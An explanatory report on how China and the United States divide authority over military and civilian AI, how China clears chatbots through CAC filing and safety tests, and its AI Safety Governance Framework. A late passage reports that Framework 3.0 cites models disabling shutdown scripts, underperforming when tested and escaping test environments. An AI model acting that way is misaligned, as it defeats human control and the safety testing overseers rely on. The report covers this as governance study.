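# How China and the United States Govern Military and Civilian AI, and What That Means for Managing Shared Risks

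## Who holds authority over AI in each country

China and the United States lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and account for most of the field's progress, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). Both governments regulate the AI that companies offer to the public, and both are bringing AI into their armed forces. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, also carry dangers that cross borders. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital network threatens hospitals in Shanghai as much as in Chicago. In May 2026 President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing, and the summit produced a plan for government talks on AI. What such talks can achieve depends partly on who in each country has the power to make decisions about AI, who checks those decisions and who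 is accountable for them.

China and the United States distribute authority over AI very differently. China is a Party-state, in which bodies of the Chinese Communist Party set policy and direct the ministries that carry it out. The US Constitution divides power among a president, a Congress and the courts, and leaves much to the fifty states. Neither system was designed with AI in mind, and in both countries a dozen or more agencies now deal with it.

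### China: the Party, the cabinet and the army

The State Council, led by Premier Li Qiang, is China's cabinet and its highest executive body under the constitution. It includes the civilian ministries. The Party's Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee, which Xi leads as the Party's general secretary, rank above the State Council politically. Since 2018, the first article of the constitution has put the Party's leadership at the centre of the whole system, so this ranking is based on law as well as custom.

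The Party steers the ministries largely through commissions. Each commission is a group of senior leaders in charge of one policy field across all the ministries involved. Some organisations report directly to a commission, and state organisations also have a Party committee inside them, according to Sheehan's map of the AI bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* The Party also controls senior appointments, which gives ministers a strong reason to interpret its leaders' signals correctly.

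Chinese leaders usually set the direction of policy, and lower bodies work out the details. In 2024 the Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution that included a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Commissions and ministries turn such statements, which do not themselves bind companies, into rules. Sheehan finds that lower-level ministries and regulators have written almost all of China's AI regulations, with political direction and approval from the bodies above them. The State Council itself has issued the big development plans, including the 2025 "AI+" initiative for spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan warns that outsiders see the internal politics poorly, and that some formal lines of control don't operate in practice while other lines of control are real but unwritten.

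Of the commissions that matter for AI, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission is the most involved in everyday regulation. Xi chaired it until his chief of staff, Cai Qi, took over in 2023, as Zheng reported in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. The commission's working office and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and algorithms, are one organisation with two names. Official usage switches freely between the two names. In September 2026 the State Council appointed Zhang Yongjun as a deputy director of the CAC, as it would for any government agency, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026). Two months earlier, China Daily's *Nationwide campaign launched to bolster online protection of minors* (2026) had called the Party office the top cyber regulator.

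The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is responsible for propaganda, internet content and a growing share of AI. He runs both the state agency and the Party office, and is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. In *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* ("Better serving the country and benefiting the people through governance of the online environment"), published in the Party journal *Qiushi*, Zhuang (2026) called the Party's overall leadership the essential feature of China's way of governing the internet. He also wrote that this work now extends beyond information to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents.

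The Central Science and Technology Commission was created in a March 2023 reorganisation. It is headed by Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. The science ministry serves as its office, much as the CAC does for the cyberspace commission. Xi chairs the Central National Security Commission, on which Cai Qi also holds a post. Two other vice premiers oversee parts of the field. He Lifeng handles finance and trade negotiations with Washington, and Zhang Guoqing handles industry. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the result "fragmented by design", arguing that Xi has balanced his senior colleagues' portfolios and kept any one of them from controlling the full AI agenda. The division of portfolios is clear, but this account of Xi's motive is hard to test.

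#### What the civilian bodies do

China's binding rules on AI come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Its regulations cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content, and it clears generative AI services for public release through a filing procedure. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI. It co-signs the CAC's rules, and its research institutes do much of the technical work on the standards and testing that support them.

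The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's economic planning agency and has power over large investments. Despite its name, it is a government body, not a Party commission. Its main AI task is to promote the technology. It leads the AI+ plan and has a large role in computing infrastructure. In July 2026 it issued a plan for international AI cooperation, which LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) summarises. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries. Sheehan could not establish how this works in practice because Beijing never announced the role.

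The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) plans and funds research and advises the top leadership on the direction of the science. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in AI diplomacy, and its arms control department coordinates AI matters within the ministry. The ministry has neither the rank nor the budget to direct the domestic agencies whose cooperation might be needed to carry out an international commitment.

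The remaining civilian authorities are two security ministries. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) is the national police, and it enforces the rules on companies' network security and investigates cybercrime. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the intelligence service, and it also has a role in testing for software vulnerabilities. In September 2026, its minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). Several Chinese ministries can claim authority over the same problem, which helps explain why an intelligence chief would comment on AI regulation.

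#### The separate military chain

The Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs, commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which belongs to the Party. None of these ministries has command over troops. Formally, the Party and the state each have a CMC, but the two have in effect the same members. China also has a Ministry of National Defense under the State Council, which deals with foreign militaries and the public but does not command troops either.

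The premier therefore runs the government but has no authority over the generals who run the army. Only Xi has authority to direct both. By October 2026 his purges had left the CMC with a single member besides himself, General Zhang Shengmin, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Zhang Shengmin joined the Politburo that month and now sits there with Vice Premiers He Lifeng and Zhang Guoqing, but membership gives none of them authority over another's organisation.

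China's civilian and military bodies have contact at lower levels. Under military-civil fusion, a policy of moving technology, firms and people between the civilian economy and the armed forces, planning officials and military offices both look for commercial technology with military uses. This lets the People's Liberation Army (PLA) learn what a civilian laboratory has built, but it does not let the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) inspect what the PLA does with it. A serious disagreement between the PLA and the CAC would have to go up to Xi Jinping or remain unresolved.

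### The United States: divided powers

An American president governs AI mostly by directing the rest of the executive branch, usually through executive orders and presidential memoranda. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump set AI policy for the military and the intelligence agencies. He gave their heads 120 days to rewrite purchasing procedures so that new models from several vendors could reach their staff quickly. He also used the memorandum to cancel National Security Memorandum-25, the previous president's policy on the subject, and his successor can cancel NSPM-11 just as easily.

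The standard closing provisions of NSPM-11 show the limits of the president's power over agencies. Agencies must carry out the memorandum within existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning money that Congress has approved. The memorandum does not change the authority that statutes give to a department. A president can press a cabinet secretary to use a legal power in a certain way, but cannot create a power that Congress never granted.

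Each U.S. agency's authority over AI depends largely on what the statutes cover. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of chips and software under export control law. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models by agreement with companies but cannot block their release. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, whether or not AI is involved. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency CISA, helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure. The Energy Department and its nuclear security arm, the NNSA, can judge whether a model reveals nuclear secrets. The State Department conducts diplomacy, and the Treasury has become involved in AI policy through finance and the trade talks with China, which Secretary Scott Bessent leads. Inside the White House, one office (OSTP) advises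 on science and technology and another (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy. Asia Society concludes that these bodies have almost no power to control the release of the most advanced models.

The administration has responded to this sprawl by creating a task force. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. They coordinate the agencies and report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The group has no statutory authority, as Stan points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so it can recommend policies but others must sign them. It may also struggle to agree on what to recommend, because senior officials disagree about regulation. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new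 AI playbook*, places Bessent and Wiles among those who have encouraged some oversight of new models, and Michael among those who fear that regulation will slow American companies down.

#### Congress, the courts and the states

Unlike a presidential order, an act of Congress can create an agency, give it power over private companies and make that power outlast an election. Congress also controls federal spending, because the Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, which it uses every year in a defence authorisation act. The Senate confirms the heads of departments, and committees of both houses can summon them to testify.

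US courts review government decisions only when somebody sues. A company that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers under a statute can ask a judge to set the decision aside. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of an unclear law, which matters because agencies often stretch older laws to cover AI. Courts can also restrain the president on national security matters. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorized it. However, judges tend to give the executive more room in military matters, and lawsuits move slowly compared with how quickly companies release models.

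US states can regulate AI without Washington's permission. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. Congress can override state rules by passing a federal law on the same matter. A president can challenge state laws in court or put financial pressure on the states, but cannot repeal a state law by executive order alone. Chinese provinces have no comparable independence. They run local experiments and issue local rules within limits set by the central government.

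#### The companies

Private companies own the American frontier models and decide what to train and when to release it. The people who understand a new model best usually work in a few small teams at these companies. The government has to buy access, negotiate for it or find a law that compels it. Private companies also own much of China's frontier AI, but the legal starting point differs. Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier research that contrasts a Chinese preference for licensing certain AI systems, which makes companies wait for approval, with an American preference for prohibiting particular conduct, which lets companies do anything not prohibited. In both countries, the people who know the most about the technology tend not to be the ones with legal power over it, a mismatch that Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap.

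#### The American military chain

The US president is commander in chief of the armed forces. His orders go to the Secretary of War, whose department was called the Department of Defense until September 2025, and then to the commanders in the field. As in China, a single leader heads both the civilian and the military side of government.

The United States differs from China in having more institutions besides the presidency that deal with both military and civilian AI. Congress funds both and can question officials from both, and federal courts can hear cases about both. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, belongs to the Department of War but also helps set policy on commercial models. A civilian agency that objects to a military use of AI can raise the objection with other institutions before it reaches the president,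 although the agency may well lose.

### Deciding, overseeing and answering

Authority over AI involves three functions, which newspaper accounts often combine when they ask who is "in charge". Decision-making is the power to set a rule or order an action. Oversight is the power to examine what others have done and press or compel them to change it. Responsibility means having to answer for the result and facing some consequence if it is bad. One office can hold all three, but it can easily have one without the others.

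Chinese agencies normally make civilian AI decisions through joint rulemaking. In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT together issued opinions on governing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The consultancy Trivium China described the opinions as groundwork for the country's first dedicated policy on agents. The following month, Trump signed an executive order telling US civilian and military agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of government systems (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He could issue the order without the interagency agreement that the Chinese opinions required, but every agency that received it still needed money and legal authority to act.

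Chinese oversight is most visible when the state examines companies and users. Between 2021 and 2025, regulators ran more than 60 special campaigns against online content, removed 828 million items and took action against 170 million accounts. These are Zhuang's own figures, which Cowhig translated in *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (2026), and they measure effort better than success. Checks on the state itself are weaker. China's legislature has a formal duty to supervise the State Council, but it works under Party leadership, and Chinese courts cannot strike down a national law. In Washington, one branch of government can examine another in public. The House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing in January on the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. A hearing cannot by itself change the plan, but it lets members question the executive on the record, and Congress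 also votes on the budget.

The clearest Chinese case of someone being held responsible comes from the army and has no stated connection with AI. Zhang Youxia, one of the country's top generals, lost his seat on the CMC in August 2026 after an investigation for suspected "serious violations of discipline and law", as CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reported from state media. Other officers could see that he had been punished, but could not learn from the brief public explanation which decision, if any, had led to his removal.

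American policy on military AI is more explicit about who is responsible, but vaguer about the consequences they face. Under the White House memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for ensuring that the use of AI complies with the law and respects civil liberties. The memorandum sets no penalty for breaching that duty and gives outsiders no right to sue over it. Any consequence would have to come through dismissal, a military court, a congressional committee, or a lawsuit under another law.

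The table gives the general powers of the main bodies, on the civilian and the military side of each country.

| Group | Body | General power over AI | Who stands above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese civilian** | State Council | Heads the ministries; issues national development plans | Party leadership |
| | CAC | Regulates content, data and algorithms; clears generative AI services | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (Cai Qi) |
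| | NDRC | Plans investment; leads the AI+ plan; coordinates policy | State Council (Ding Xuexiang's portfolio) |
| | MIIT | Oversees industrial uses and technical standards | State Council (Zhang Guoqing's portfolio) |
| | MOST | Plans and funds research | Central Science and Technology Commission (Ding Xuexiang) |
| | Foreign ministry | Represents China in AI diplomacy | State Council and the Party's foreign affairs commission |
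| | MPS and MSS | Police network security; gather intelligence | State Council and Party security bodies |
| **Chinese military** | CMC | Commands the armed forces | Xi Jinping, as chairman |
| | PLA | Acquires and uses military AI | CMC |
| **American civilian** | President and White House offices | Direct the executive branch; coordinate policy | Voters, Congress and the courts, each within limits |
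| | Commerce Department | Controls exports; tests models through CAISI | President |
| | Treasury and State Department | Manage economic policy and diplomacy | President |
| | Homeland Security and Energy | Protect civilian networks; assess nuclear risks | President |
| | Federal Trade Commission | Acts against deception of consumers | Congress and the courts, within limits |
| | Congress | Makes law, votes money, holds hearings | Voters; courts can strike down its laws |
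| | Federal courts | Decide whether government acts are lawful | Higher courts and the Constitution |
| | State governments | Make and enforce their own AI laws | Federal law, where it conflicts |
| **American military** | Department of War | Buys and uses military AI; sets weapons policy | President, as commander in chief |
| | NSA | Gathers signals intelligence; secures classified systems | Secretary of War and director of national intelligence |

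## How China clears generative AI services for public release

Anyone offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China must first clear it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT was released.

The CAC already had some experience regulating algorithms. The law firm Han Kun's overview of China's AI regulations, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), begins with rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media followed in January 2023. Under both, a provider must file its algorithm with the CAC if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. That test comes from a 2018 regulation on forums, live streams and similar services, and officials interpret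 it broadly enough to cover almost any general chatbot.

### From the draft to the final rules

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. Under the draft, every provider of a public generative AI service had to submit a security assessment before launch. Providers had to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, and their output had to meet the same standard. They also had to check users' real identities and, if a model produced banned content, retrain it within three months. Fines could reach 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Critics objected that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of billions of web pages or prevent a language model from ever making a mistake.

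The final text is softer than the draft. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the English translation in AGORA, require only that providers "employ effective measures" to improve their training data. They drop the identity check and the separate fines, and they require an assessment and a filing only for services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. They also add an article committing to equal weight for development and security.

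By then, six other agencies had joined the CAC as issuers: the planning commission (NDRC), the ministries for education, science and technology, industry, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Several of them are responsible for promoting technology, and their involvement may well explain the softer text, though the agencies negotiated in private.

The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They also cover services offered through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. The provider is legally responsible for the output as its producer. It must stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also keep a channel open for complaints. Inspectors can require the provider to explain where the training data came from, how annotators labelled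 them and how the algorithm works. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it.

### One chatbot's route to approval

A start-up in Hangzhou that has trained its own language model needs a national filing to put a general chatbot built on that model in the app stores. The filing starts at the Zhejiang provincial cyberspace office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). If the start-up had built the chatbot on a model that another company had already filed, it could have asked the same office for a simpler local registration.

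The start-up first tests the model, or pays an outside laboratory to test it, and reports the results in a security assessment. It submits the assessment to the provincial office with a filing form, its user agreement, the instructions its data annotators followed, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials accounts so they can test the chatbot themselves. The office can return the file for corrections, and several rounds of corrections can take up much of the time the process takes.

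When the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the file to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it together with other agencies. If they approve, the service receives a filing number and a place on a public list. The CAC does not publish rejections. Once approved, the start-up must show the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page. It also enters its algorithm in a separate online register, with an assessment of the algorithm's risks.

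Filing in the city of Beijing took two months on average by February 2026, according to officials at a press conference covered in GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city's cyberspace office gives companies one-on-one guidance. By then, 216 models had completed the process in Beijing, more than anywhere else in the country.

### What the safety test measures

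The security assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the test methods. The company writes its own question banks to the standard's specifications and updates them at least once a month.

| Part of the test | Minimum material | Minimum sample | Required result |
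|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of all listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions covering 17 risks | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | All data of each type, such as text or images | 4,000 items per type | At least 96% acceptable |
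| Training data, checked by software | All data of each type | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight involve content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, pornography, and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including their privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which matter for sensitive uses such as medical information.

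A company needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. That makes at least 850 questions on political content, public order and discrimination, and at least 280 on the other risks. The company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. A model can pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contain a listed risk. The company is expected to catch much of this risky output with other tools. It must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, screen what users type, and suspend service to people who keep entering illegal material.

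The third row of the table limits refusals, so a company can't make a chatbot look safe by having it decline every question about China. The model may refuse no more than 15 of 300 questions sampled from a bank that covers China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. A chatbot that refused to discuss topics such as the Qing dynasty would also soon lose Chinese users.

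The company also has to check each website or dataset before collecting training data from it. If more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy" material, the company cannot use that source.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself. But regulators use it to judge filings, so ignoring it would be a large risk. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which face the test themselves, helped draft the standard along with universities and state institutes. The companies had engineers who knew what was feasible. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models so often. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after each important update, and a company racing a rival to release has a reason to rush that work.

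### Catching services that skip the procedure

According to the CAC's latest notice on filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed national filing by 31 October 2026, and provincial offices had registered another 955 apps and functions that run on filed models.

Many other services never filed. In April 2026 the CAC started a campaign against misuse of AI applications, and its first targets included unfiled models. By early July, authorities had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's report on the first phase, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The figure also includes products with weak content filters or missing labels, so it doesn't show how many had skipped filing. Provincial offices carried out much of the enforcement. Beijing's office removed apps and accounts, while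 Guangdong's combined technical scans with site visits and summoned companies for talks.

Penalties for offering a generative AI service without the required assessment can be mild. Two of ten enforcement cases that Xinhua carried in September 2026 involved this violation. A Sichuan company offered chat and image generation inside WeChat and had also failed to label the output. Regulators took its program offline. A Jiangsu company ran two websites that passed users' questions to several large models through APIs. The local office warned it and ordered it to fix the problem and deal severely with the staff responsible. The CAC mentioned no fine in either case, although it reported fines for several companies with data leaks or hacked websites.

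App stores do part of the checking. Huawei added a review of filings and labels to its store during the campaign. In November 2026, Apple gave developers a page for declaring generative AI features in apps they distribute in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). The same month, the business news outlet Yicai reported that Apple had completed a filing of its own to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops.

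### Rules added since 2023

Since September 2025, labelling rules have required providers to put two labels on AI-generated content, one that users can see or hear and one hidden in the file's metadata. The hidden label records that the content is synthetic, which provider's service produced it and a reference number. An investigator can use it to trace a fake photograph back to a company, unless someone has stripped the metadata. In February 2026 regulators began a crackdown on unlabelled false information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest.

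The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI that commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article imposes few obligations on companies. The higher fines elsewhere in the law matter more, because the Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties. Those fines now reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases.

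In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments issued further rules for AI that imitates a human personality, such as companion chatbots. The rules took effect in July. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reported that providers may not give third parties the data from users' conversations and must plan for safety from launch to shutdown. Also in July, the CAC announced filings for seven AI services that run on the phone itself, according to Merits & Tree. Such services are harder to supervise remotely, so the national standard requires their providers to keep safety logs and to update the keyword lists whenever the phone is online.

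China still has no general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but left it out in 2025. On 31 July 2026, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi promised faster work on the law, according to the technology site IT Home. The law was not among the bills in Xinhua's account of the legislature's session that August. For now, the filing system is based mainly on ministry rules, which agencies can change quickly.

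### Is a filing a licence?

Some researchers regard the procedure as licensing, although it isn't called that. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, cited work that says China prefers to license AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation worldwide, lists the CAC's notices under "Authorisation, registration and licensing". In practice, a company that launches a chatbot without a filing number risks losing the chatbot, and officials can delay a launch by asking for more corrections.

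Whether the procedure is called a filing or a licence matters in Chinese law. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, ministries cannot create a licence through their own rules. An agency must decide on a licence application within a deadline and give reasons for a refusal, which the applicant can challenge in court. A company with a stalled filing may therefore have less legal protection than one that has been refused a licence. The Interim Measures mention permits only in a separate article, on services that need one under another law. Their article on filing omits the draft's wording on assessment "before" a service reaches the public, although the 2018 regulation still requires an assessment when a service goes online.

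The argument against the licensing view is that filing has become faster and lighter in practice. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that the CAC cleared 446 services in 2025. The CAC cleared 497 in the first ten months of 2026. Clearances rose that year from 48 in January and February to 133 in September and October, while local registrations rose from 46 to 224. Developers who build on a filed model can now avoid the national review.

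These totals are limited evidence that reviews have become easier, because more applicants would raise them even if each review were as strict as before, and nobody outside the government can count the companies that gave up. Beijing's two-month average is better evidence of speed, but it comes from the city that runs the procedure and has handled the most filings. This evidence suggests that the filing works like a licence at launch, but that the CAC now grants it fairly routinely.

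### What the procedure leaves out

The Interim Measures apply only when a service reaches the mainland public. A laboratory can train and study a model of any size without filing it, and a bank can build a chatbot for its own staff. This exemption spares researchers paperwork, but it also means that the CAC may know nothing about a dangerous model while its developer is still testing it or using it in-house. The measures don't mention the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Several Chinese companies publish theirs for anyone to download. A company that runs a chatbot on those weights for the Chinese public must file, but the measures set no test for putting the weights online.

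The rules also do not cover military use, though the text does not name the armed forces. They apply only to services offered to the public, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can use AI without offering such a service.

For public services, the system gives the CAC good control over content and makes clear who is responsible for it. The filing number links an app to a company, the hidden label links a file to a provider, and the provider is responsible for the output.

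Officials learn much less from the test about what a model can do. The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to help design a biological weapon, break into computer networks unaided or escape its operators' control, although instructions for a terrorist attack could count as prohibited content. The filing test mostly counts bad answers and refusals in a sample of questions, whereas evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities try to find out what a skilled and persistent user could get from a model. A model could refuse 95% of openly harmful requests and still help someone who words them more cleverly.

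The Chinese government recognises some of these dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate document that lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. Asia Society nevertheless finds that Beijing lacks "a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, but the standard test would not show whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

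## Who assesses severe AI risks in China

The AI Safety Governance Framework addresses severe risks that the CAC's filing test barely measures. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, covers models that help people build weapons or attack computer networks, and AI systems that escape human control. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Both are guidance, so neither gives any agency the power to stop a dangerous model.

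### Who wrote the framework

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, and CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, released version 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. TC260 also produced the standard that the filing test is based on. CNCERT/CC organised the drafting of version 2.0, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

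Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found leading research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei among the many other contributors named in the document's acknowledgements. They therefore read the document as a guide to what China's AI policy experts think, and possibly to future rules.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Version 2.0 warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It says extremists could gather this knowledge using models that look up outside documents while answering. One of its remedies is to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data, but that would do little to stop a model from finding the same material through a search.

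To address loss of control, version 2.0 recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system's work. It suggests circuit breakers and a "one-click" control for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes in this version.

Version 2.0 also contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Criminals could retrain one for their own purposes, and a flaw in a popular model could spread to every product built on it. Version 2.0 proposes assessing such flaws more thoroughly, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

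The safety guidance covers a model's whole life. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) considered this a significant shift from the first version's list of risks. The advice for developers who have not yet released anything includes keeping the ability to return to an earlier version of a model.

### How the grading works

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework introduced a way to grade AI risks so that higher risks get stricter safeguards. The grade depends on what the system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Regulators in fields such as finance or health are supposed to adapt the scheme to their own work.

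A system that recommends films to a few thousand people would presumably get a low grade, while one that helps run a national power grid would get a much higher one. The scheme is less useful for a model still in the laboratory, because two of the three factors describe a product in use. It also barely covers misuse, where the danger depends on what the most harmful user could do with the model.

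Ten days after the release, TC260 began turning the scheme into a formal national standard on grading by inviting organisations to help draft it.

### What legal force it has

The framework is a non-binding TC260 technical document. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn.

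Regulators may also follow the framework as a benchmark when they supervise AI products, although it is not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, made this point about version 3.0 in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

### What changed in version 3.0

The list of drafters for the AI Safety Governance Framework changed with version 3.0 in 2026. The CAC's announcement, 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists TC260, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, but not CNCERT/CC.

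The new text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is much more specific about AI systems that act on their own. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework concludes that such behaviour threatens both the validity of safety testing and human control. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task might launch a cyberattack without being asked to, and that self-improving AI might develop faster than people can foresee or control.

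TC260 also lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the framework covers both. American officials would be very unlikely to accept their own export controls as a topic for AI safety talks.

Wang Zhiwei, an official from the CAC's support centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies test themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

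### The institutions with technical ability

Most of China's expertise on severe AI risks is outside its regulatory agencies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that Zhou Bowen heads, and Concordia AI jointly released a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that reports on AI safety in China and connects Chinese and foreign researchers.

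Their framework sets two kinds of threshold for dangerous abilities. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a red line should not be developed or deployed further. The laboratory's researchers tested current models the same month and found that none had crossed a red line. Most models had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. These tests come much closer than the filing test to measuring what a model can do. However, the laboratory has no legal power to make a company stop developing or deploying a model that crosses a red line.

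Beijing has two institutes. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence builds and studies models. In 2025, the United States added the academy to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organizations. Asia Society expects the listing to make the academy's participation in talks awkward. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance was founded in February 2025. Its head, Zeng Yi, is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has advised the United Nations on AI.

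The industry ministry (MIIT) relies on two think tanks, CAICT and CCID. CAICT wrote in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a study of AI safety governance, that safety testing was becoming harder and defences were still exploratory. CAICT studies and tests AI for the ministry, so its view is well informed.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) connects several of these institutions. It launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, with support from the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Its members include the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing academy, both ministry think tanks and an institute at Tsinghua University. CnAISDA represents China in AI safety exchanges but does not test models itself. Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that a new China-led world AI body would take over its role abroad.

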